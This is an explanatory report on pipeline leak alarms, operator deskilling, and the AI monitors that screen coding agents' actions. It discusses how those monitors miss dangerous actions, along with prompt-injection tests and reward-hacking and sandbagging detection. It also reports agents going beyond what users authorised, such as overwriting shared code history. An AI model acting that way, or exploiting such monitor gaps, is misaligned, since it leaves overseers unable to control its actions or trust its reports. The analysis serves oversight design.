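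The control-room rule, 49 CFR 195.446, covers alarms that need an answer within minutes, but it sets no time limit for answering a leak alarm. Its deadlines apply to paperwork, such as the monthly review of false alarms. The rule also requires a written division of authority, but PHMSA's account of the superintendent at San Pedro Bay suggests that this helps only if people follow it.

A 2022 PHMSA rule requires companies to close the valves around a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it, on most large pipelines built after the rule took effect. At Marshall, the 30 minutes would have started about 17 hours after the pipe broke, because until then nobody in the control room had accepted that it was broken. Because the limit starts at identification, it doesn't restrict the hours that people spend explaining an alarm away; to do that, it would have to start at the alarm.

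### Who stops the line

A company can count the time allowed for a response from the alarm by ordering staff to stop the line first and investigate afterwards, or by letting the machine stop it. The usual alternative is to have a person approve each stop, so whoever wants to shut down must first show that it is justified.

Operators have good reasons to prefer approval. A stopped pipeline earns nothing, a refinery at the far end may run short, and restarting can set off more leak alarms. The company also always pays for a needless stop itself, while a spill is unlikely in any given year and part of its damage falls on other people.

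A rough calculation shows when those reasons are strong enough. Suppose one leak alarm in 100 is real, in line with Kuprewicz's estimate, and a needless stop costs $50,000, as assumed earlier. Suppose also that staff stop the line for half of the real alarms and a tenth of the false ones when a person must approve the stop, and for nine in ten of all alarms under a stop-first rule. The table gives the expected cost over 100 alarms for a leak where a prompt stop would save $80 million, half the damage at San Pedro Bay, and for one where it would save $1 million.

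| Design | Needless stops | Cost if a prompt stop saves $80 million | Cost if it saves $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves the stop | 10 | $40.5 million | $1 million |
| Staff must stop first | 89 | $12.5 million | $4.6 million |
| The machine stops the line | 99 | $5 million | $5 million |

On these assumptions, the stop-first rule becomes cheaper than approval once a prompt stop would save about $10 million. A saving that large is plausible for a line under a bay or a river, but doubtful for one that mostly has pinhole leaks in empty country. False alarms matter as much as leaks. The pipeline at Gramercy still had 60 leak alarms a day after its operator cleaned up the system, and nobody could run it if every alarm required a stop.

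Written rules worked poorly in the accidents already described. The San Pedro Bay crew did not follow their stop-first procedure. Enbridge staff found reasons why the ten-minute limit did not apply to a line that was still filling. People can most easily set aside such a rule when they already have an explanation for the alarm, which is when they are supposed to follow it.

A "stop first" rule also has to cover the restart, because Beta's crew repeatedly stopped the pump and then switched it on again. Before a restart, the rule could require evidence that would look different if there were a leak, such as the results of a daylight search, and the agreement of someone who had not spent the night defending the first explanation. Without these requirements, crews can end up only pausing the pump briefly before each restart.

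Automatic shutdown gets round the argument, but it can damage the pipe. The formula for the pressure drop from a sudden leak also gives the rise when a valve suddenly stops the flow. For oil with a density of 850 kg per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second and a flow of 1.5 metres per second,

Δp = 850 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,275,000 pascals

or about 185 pounds per square inch. Just downstream of Marshall the pressure before the rupture was 486, so a surge of that size would have added more than a third. A weak spot that had held until then might fail, and a false alarm would have caused a real leak. The full surge occurs only if the valve closes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the line and back, which takes 40 seconds on a 20 km line. Closing the valve over several minutes, and stopping the pumps first, avoids most of it at the price of some extra oil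 if the leak is real.

A company can use different designs for different alarms. The threshold for stopping a line can be much stricter than the one for alerting a person. A machine could stop the pumps when the pressure collapses and the outflow falls far below the inflow at the same time, a pattern that few harmless events produce for long. A smaller imbalance could instead start a ten-minute timer, and the pumps would stop automatically unless the controller found evidence of a harmless cause in that time. The controller could still be wrong, but would have to act to keep the oil flowing, whereas staff at Marshall had to act to stop it.

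## What happens to inspectors' and operators' skill

A controller who has ten minutes to find a harmless cause for an imbalance needs to know how the line behaves, and people mostly learn that by running it. If software runs and watches the line most of the time, the controller may have had little practice when a real alarm comes.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and process plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operators no longer do the routine work that built their skill, but they still have to handle the hardest cases. They need to be more skilled than average because something unusual has normally gone wrong by the time they take over.

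Bainbridge described three things that operators lose or lack when they mostly monitor an automated plant. The first is skill at manual control. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has only watched for years may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the oscillation. The second is knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people recall less easily the less they use it, and which classroom teaching without practice does not supply. The third is a picture of what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture, but an operator called to the desk by an alarm has to act without it.

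The loss of skill can take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand. Bainbridge suspected that such plants were "riding on" the skills of these first operators, which later ones would not have. Frequent alarms at least make operators think about the process, so the most reliable systems, which raise the fewest alarms, may need the most spending on training. By the same reasoning, a company that eliminates its false alarms also removes some of its controllers' practice.

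### Losing a skill, never learning it, and leaning on the aid

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with few measurements, and "deskilling" covers several changes that need different evidence.

| What happens | Example | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| People lose a skill | A controller who once ran the line by hand can no longer explain a pressure drop | The same people's unaided work before and after years with the machine, beside people who never had it |
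| People never learn it | A controller who has always had leak software cannot read the pressure trends | Unaided work by people who trained with the machine and people who trained without it |
| People do worse only while the aid is present | A reviewer looks only where the software puts a highlight | The same people's work with the aid and soon afterwards without it |

Experiments often measure only how well people perform with AI help. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looking for faults did better when the AI was right, and worse or no better when it was wrong. These results matter to a factory, but they don't show whether people's ability to find faults on their own had changed.

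### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The most discussed measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. One standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can become cancer.

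In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that adopted AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the doctors' unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic.

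| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't say why the rate fell, because other things changed that winter. Separating them requires similar clinics that did not adopt AI:

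effect of AI = (change at clinics with AI) − (change at clinics without AI)

The study measured a 6-point fall in detection at clinics with AI, but not the change at clinics without AI over the same months. If detection had fallen by 4 points at the clinics without AI, AI would account for 2 of the 6 points. If it had risen by 1 point there, AI would account for a 7-point fall.

There is good reason to suspect such a change. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of all patients, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

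The aided rate was 25.3%, below the unaided rate from before the clinics had AI. This could mean that the doctors had become worse by more than the software could make up for, or that there was less to find in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group already depend on it.

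The detection rate also fell more for the five women among the doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the women's examinations account for two thirds of the drop in detections. A group that starts with an unusually high rate will often fall back by chance, as the researchers acknowledge for the two clinics with the highest initial rates.

Two other measures, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the common objection that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but the objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. The fall was not statistically significant because the counts vary so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level, but there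 were too few of them to rule out a large change.

In an exchange of letters with critics, three of the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. The critics included van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

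A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

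| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and people who ignore an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it.

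Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish drop was real but temporary. If so, it was more like a habit of waiting for the software's marks than a loss of skill.

Evidence from Japan counts against even a temporary drop. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In the rooms without it, detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. Doctors could also have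 improved for other reasons over three years.

As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Harm is a real possibility, but one medical study is too little evidence to assume that a few months of using a detector will make an experienced inspector worse.

### Pilots could still fly but lost track of the flight

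Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gradually removed the automation while 16 Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in aircraft with a computer that follows the route.

The 16 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. With both the autopilot and its guidance display off, they strayed from course on 1 of 48 arrival segments, although only two of them said they ever practised this way.

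| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The others mostly remembered how to work the equipment, but did not keep checking where they were and what had to happen next.

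The researchers also switched off the system that would have announced instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave a false reading, only 11 looked at the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

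The staff at Marshall and San Pedro Bay similarly noticed the abnormal readings but explained them wrongly. Casner and colleagues could not measure a decline in skill, however, because they tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores or comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. A decline is more plausible in radio navigation, because all 16 recalled thorough training in it and none had kept practising.

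In an older experiment that did measure change over time, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position had become significantly worse. However, these people had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can still follow what the computer is doing.

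Following along may preserve the skill. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following along on ordinary flights and so lost the skill. But the pilots may just as well have been less attentive that day.

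### Controllers and inspectors

It is hard to find long-term measurements of how automation changes the unaided skill of pipeline controllers, offshore technicians or structural inspectors. Specialists in non-destructive testing (NDT), the examination of parts for flaws without damaging them, treat the loss of skill as a risk. A 2025 talk, *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, lists it among the challenges of bringing AI into the field. But research on inspectors working with machines started late. Bertovic (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, set out to explore the human risks of automation-assisted testing for the first time.

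The trade publication Quality Magazine describes experienced inspectors retiring faster than the industry can replace them, and younger ones who are good with software but lack basic training. Those changes would widen the gap in knowledge between newer and older inspectors even if no inspector used AI, so a company that finds such a gap can't assume that the machines caused it.

The argument that automation deskills industrial inspectors therefore rests on an analogy with doctors. Someone who reviews photographs of valves is doing much the same thing as a doctor looking for polyps, and both may come to wait for the software to highlight something. But they differ in how often they find anything. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in about one examination in four, so they had regular practice even with the software off. An inspector who encounters one fault in 2,000 checks gets hardly any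 practice, and may lose the skill faster or may never have developed it.

A controller's work is more like the pilots' navigation, because the hard part is understanding what the readings mean together. But leaks are so rare that controllers would struggle to learn this even without automation. If four controllers share a desk that has one real leak every five years, each will be on duty for an average of one leak every 20 years. The NTSB found in 2005 that controllers learned mainly on the job and became very proficient at daily operations, but had to learn to detect leaks some other way. It had raised problems with controllers' training, selection or qualification in six of the accidents it reviewed. The controllers at San Pedro Bay had no formal training on their leak detection system, so their case fits this pattern better than it fits a loss of skill through automation.

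### What people gain from an aid

Working with an aid can also improve people's skill. The doctors in Japan who were good at detection improved in rooms without AI, possibly because they had learned what to look for from months of seeing the software's marks. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese team, cites a retrospective study reporting that trainees who began with an aid had better quality scores in later colonoscopies. Neither result is from a randomised trial, and in Norway the less experienced doctors kept no clear benefit once the software was removed.

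Whether operators keep or build their skill may depend on what the aid displays. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), giving people a recommendation with a simple explanation tends to make them follow it even when it is wrong, often because they engage with it only superficially. The paper proposes explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. For example, if controllers are likely to mistake a leak for excess water, the alarm could say "possible leak" and add that excess water would not make the outflow keep falling. A controller who reads such notes for a year could learn some hydraulics.

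Working with a detector also requires new skills. Company trainers told the NTSB that controllers found leak detection tools and trend screens hardest to understand. At San Pedro Bay, the crew trusted an estimated leak location, and more years of running the line by hand would not have taught them that such estimates were unreliable for small leaks.

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" when a tool takes over part of a job and people turn their attention to the rest. They consider this harmless as long as people keep the abilities they need when the tool is absent or wrong. People can do without some unaided skills entirely. No one can see the inside wall of a buried pipe without a tool, so an analyst's skill there has always been in reading signals. Bainbridge noted that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically, and nobody needs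 to be able to take over quickly.

### Which losses would matter most

A rough calculation can show which skills most deserve protection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector finds 95% of faults and a person finds 40% of those it misses. Suppose also that the detector is out of service 2% of the time, and that the person finds 80% of faults during those periods.

| Change in the person's skill | Share of all faults caught |
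|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Finds 60% instead of 80% when the detector is out of service | 96.3% |
| Finds 30% instead of 40% of the detector's misses | 96.2% |
| Wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten | 87.3% |

Inspectors' loss of a quarter of their unaided ability makes a difference of less than half a percentage point here, because the detector is nearly always working. A company with these weakened inspectors would do worse than one with skilled inspectors and no detector only if the detector were out of service almost half the time. Errors in judging alerts make about 20 times as much difference. The table treats outages as random, but a storm that cuts the data link may also damage the pipe, which would make unaided skill more valuable. Even so, a training budget should go first to judging alerts, a skill that the colonoscopy studies did not test separately.

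### Simulators and unaided practice

In its 2005 study, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator, PHMSA, to require that controllers train on simulated leaks, either on a computer or on paper. At the time, 23 of 91 control centres reported having a simulator. The board drew partly on the August 2003 North American blackout, after which an industry council concluded that electricity grid controllers also needed practice with abnormal operations. PHMSA encouraged all 421 operators of hazardous liquid pipelines to review the study, according to Safety+Health's *PHMSA warns operators about hazardous liquid leaks*. PHMSA's 2009 control-room rule requires companies to give controllers the training they need.

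Simulators make up for the rarity of real leaks. On the earlier assumptions, a controller who drills every three months would face 80 simulated leaks for every real one. Trainers who used simulators told the NTSB that the simulators were invaluable for this purpose. But these trainers had chosen to use them, and the board gave no figures on whether controllers who had drilled stopped real or simulated leaks any sooner.

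Regular training may not prepare people for unfamiliar failures. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the failures no better than the others. Sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn those cases but not how to approach an unfamiliar one. Similarly, in the experiments with inserted search targets, practice with one kind of target did not help people find another.

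Bainbridge argued that training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. A still picture of the control panel is enough for faults that people can recognise from steady readings, but a leak usually shows up as a change over time, so training for leaks needs a moving simulation. The simulation should also include harmless events that look like leaks. Otherwise, every simulated alarm will be real, and controllers won't learn to tell real alarms from false ones.

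Another remedy is regular work without the aid. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, along with separate records of aided and unaided performance. Neither measured the effect. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their later examinations with the software off. The study gives a reason to schedule more unaided work only if AI did erode their skill within three months, and in that case the unaided work they were already doing was not enough to prevent it.

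Switching off leak detection on a live pipeline would also be dangerous. Instead, a controller could compare the meter readings by hand and write down a conclusion before looking at the software's, while a colleague watches for alarms. The controller would get practice without leaving the line unprotected, and the written conclusions would show the company how well controllers do without the software.

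Rotation could help in a similar way, by moving controllers for a few weeks to a line that people still run mostly by hand. There is little evidence on how well it works. It also depends on having such a line, and there will be fewer of them as companies automate.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct check, in which an organisation deliberately gives people mistaken AI advice and sees whether they notice. For a controller, the mistake might be a leak location that the pressure readings contradict. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail more often on purpose, so the drill belongs in a simulator.

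Companies could test fairly cheaply whether any of this works. They could randomly assign half of their controllers to start drills now and the other half to start in six months, then give everyone the same unfamiliar alarms just before the second group begins. If drills raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to 80%, about 80 independent decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Decisions by the same person are not fully independent, so a company with 20 controllers, 10 in each group, would need more than eight test alarms per controller, or could pool its results with other companies'.

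## How AI monitors pass cases to human overseers

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending data. Agents take far more actions than people could read, so developers use AI monitors, which are models or classifiers that read an agent's work and flag what looks unsafe. Typically, a classifier that is inexpensive to run screens everything, a stronger model reviews what the classifier flags, and a small share of cases goes to an overseer, the person with authority to decide.

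How well this works depends on what people can find out about the agent. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

### What the monitor reads

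A monitor can read an agent's actions, the text it writes, or the activity inside the model.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier that monitors its actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test cases when engineers put the explanations and results back in. When they removed the user's messages in addition to the explanations and results, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the results, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked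 it up or made it up.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it may find a bad plan while the actions still look harmless. This written reasoning may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

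That is one reason developers want monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

Overseers can come into the process at different points, and each makes a different demand on their attention.

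| What the person does | When | What calls for attention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Before it runs | A prompt every time | The agent waits, and nearly every prompt is harmless |
| Reviews flagged cases | Afterwards | A flag from a monitor | The damage may already be done |
| Interrupts a running agent | During the work | The person's own observation, or an alert | Somebody has to be watching |

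Approval gives the person a chance to prevent harm every time, but it uses the most attention. A reviewer sees far fewer cases and can spend longer on each. Interruption is most like a pipeline controller's work when no alarm has sounded, because the person has to notice a problem without a prompt.

A company can use all of these methods at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats after-the-fact monitoring of its staff's agents separately from measures that block an action, such as classifiers and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

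### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%.

Careful users would approve about 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful, but other figures in the same account suggest that many users had stopped looking. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands, though part of that gap must come from the content, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Users had also been switching the prompts off. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions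 started with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic then ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier that now replaces the prompts.

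| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, as can happen with the faults an inspection detector misses.

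The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness, habit and a growing expectation that every prompt is safe would all produce this decline, and the study did not separate their effects. Anthropic also does not report whether the dangerous command's position was random. If it was not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may partly have been those who clicked fastest.

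The 13.6% figure probably understates how well a developer would do at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk and didn't know the project, so an odd command would have stood out less. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't tell whether they overlooked the dangerous ones or read them and applied a very lenient standard.

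In Anthropic's study, testers judged a command in a stream of ordinary prompts, and no group saw the classifier's verdict. The study therefore didn't test the decision most overseers will face, which is how to judge a case that a monitor has already flagged. People may look much harder at a command with a warning attached. They may also get used to the warnings if most turn out to be false.

### From approving to interrupting

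As people gain experience with a coding agent, they seem to stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, new users let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from about 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one user instruction and the work that follows it).

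The figures could mean that experienced users supervise more efficiently, stepping in only when something is going wrong. But an agent that never pauses for permission does more work per turn, which gives the user more to object to. Many interruptions will also have had nothing to do with safety, such as when the user remembers an extra requirement. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it. The figures show that people supervise differently, but not whether they stop a larger share of harmful actions.

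### Two filters in place of a prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier gives most of the approvals. Anthropic made this mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026.

1. Some actions run without a check. These include reading files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes.
2. A fast filter reads every other action and answers yes or no. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
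3. If the fast filter flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the model still judges the action dangerous, the software blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which usually tries something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the software ends the session.

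The person hears about a pattern of blocks rather than each block. Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real overreach missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
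| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. Nine of 52 dangerous actions got through, or 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

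In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

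### A million actions a day

These rates can be used to estimate the reviewers' workload if every flag went to a person. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day that need checking, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Both numbers are assumptions. The review time of five minutes per flag is also assumed, because neither of Anthropic's accounts of auto mode gives a review time. The first three rows of the table use the published rates. The last row adds a hypothetical third stage, a stronger model that clears 98% of the remaining false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones.

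| What reviewers would read | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share that are harmful | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 83,333 |
| Flags from the fast filter | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | 7,090 |
| Flags left after both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 340 |
| Flags left after a third stage | 75 | 80 | 48% | 13 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 48 of every 49 flags would be false, and the company would need 57 people reviewing for six hours each. With only 20 people, it could read about 35% of the flags. It would then detect 29% of harmful actions instead of 83%, unless the software ranked the flags by urgency.

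Reviewers' workload hardly depends on how often agents misbehave. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, reviewing the flags would take 402 hours a day, and 17% of them would be correct. If one in 100,000 were harmful, reviewing the flags would still take 334 hours a day, but only 0.2% would be correct.

Adding the third stage solves most of the staffing problem but leads to about eight more misses a day. Whether it is worth adding depends on what those eight actions could do. An agent that deletes its own scratch files by mistake is a nuisance, but one that publishes a company's passwords may cause more damage than all the other cases together.

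Auto mode avoids this queue by sending a blocked action back to the agent, so a false alarm leads to one retry instead of taking five minutes of someone's time. Scattered false alarms are also fairly unlikely to trigger the automatic stop, since at a rate of 0.4% an agent would take about 5,000 checked actions, on average, to accumulate 20 of them. Three in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because an agent that rewords and retries a harmless action may set off the same mistake each time.

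False alarms alone could explain some customer reports of blocked sessions. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But if each session has 26 checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be enough to produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Gusto's figure would be stronger evidence if someone had checked how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

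### Error rates depend on the test

Other tests of auto mode have produced very different miss rates.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Simulated data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Real overreach by employees' agents | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous server tasks | 81% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12%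 to 7%.

The highest miss rate comes from an outside test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precise the instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. The agent took 253 actions, and another Claude model, with some human checking, labelled 142 of them as dangerous. Auto mode stopped 27 of the dangerous actions and let 115 through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions.

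Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because the rest were types that run without a check. BestHub's rates for those 160 imply that the classifier missed 64 dangerous actions, which leaves 51 that it never examined. A better classifier would not catch those 51, so a company that knows only its classifier's miss rate can badly overestimate what the whole system catches.

The 81% figure is still a poor guide to ordinary use, because the scenarios concentrate on vague requests, where auto mode is known to be weak. Reasonable people could also disagree about what the user had authorised in such requests, so some of the 115 misses may have been counted only because the labelling model was stricter than the classifier.

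Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, they would have included more harmless ones, which alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

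In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted hidden instructions in web pages and other material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the monitor, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Only 0.09% succeeded when permission checks were off.

Anthropic, which sells the product that most of these tests examine, advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to working systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless users who follow it review far more carefully than the testers did.

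### Reviewing after the fact

Developers also monitor the agents that their own employees use, often by checking records after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers below the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), then a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI wants staff to step in before an incident gets worse.

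A reviewer who works through a queue of flags can read the whole record instead of a single command, and nobody is waiting for an answer. But the agent keeps working while the flag waits. If it takes 200 actions an hour and the flag waits four hours, the agent will have taken 800 more actions before anyone looks.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models reviewing such records caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. So 40% of the alarms were real, a far higher share than in the example above, though the share would be much lower in records where agents rarely cheat. Checking 3,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The models were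 worse at detecting sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms. They caught 71% to 81% of cases, all of which the researchers had staged.

A high detection rate at one layer does not mean that a person will find out. For that to happen, the company must be monitoring the agent, a monitor must flag the case, later filters must keep it, and the reviewer must recognise it as serious:

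share of harmful cases escalated = coverage × share flagged × share kept × share recognised

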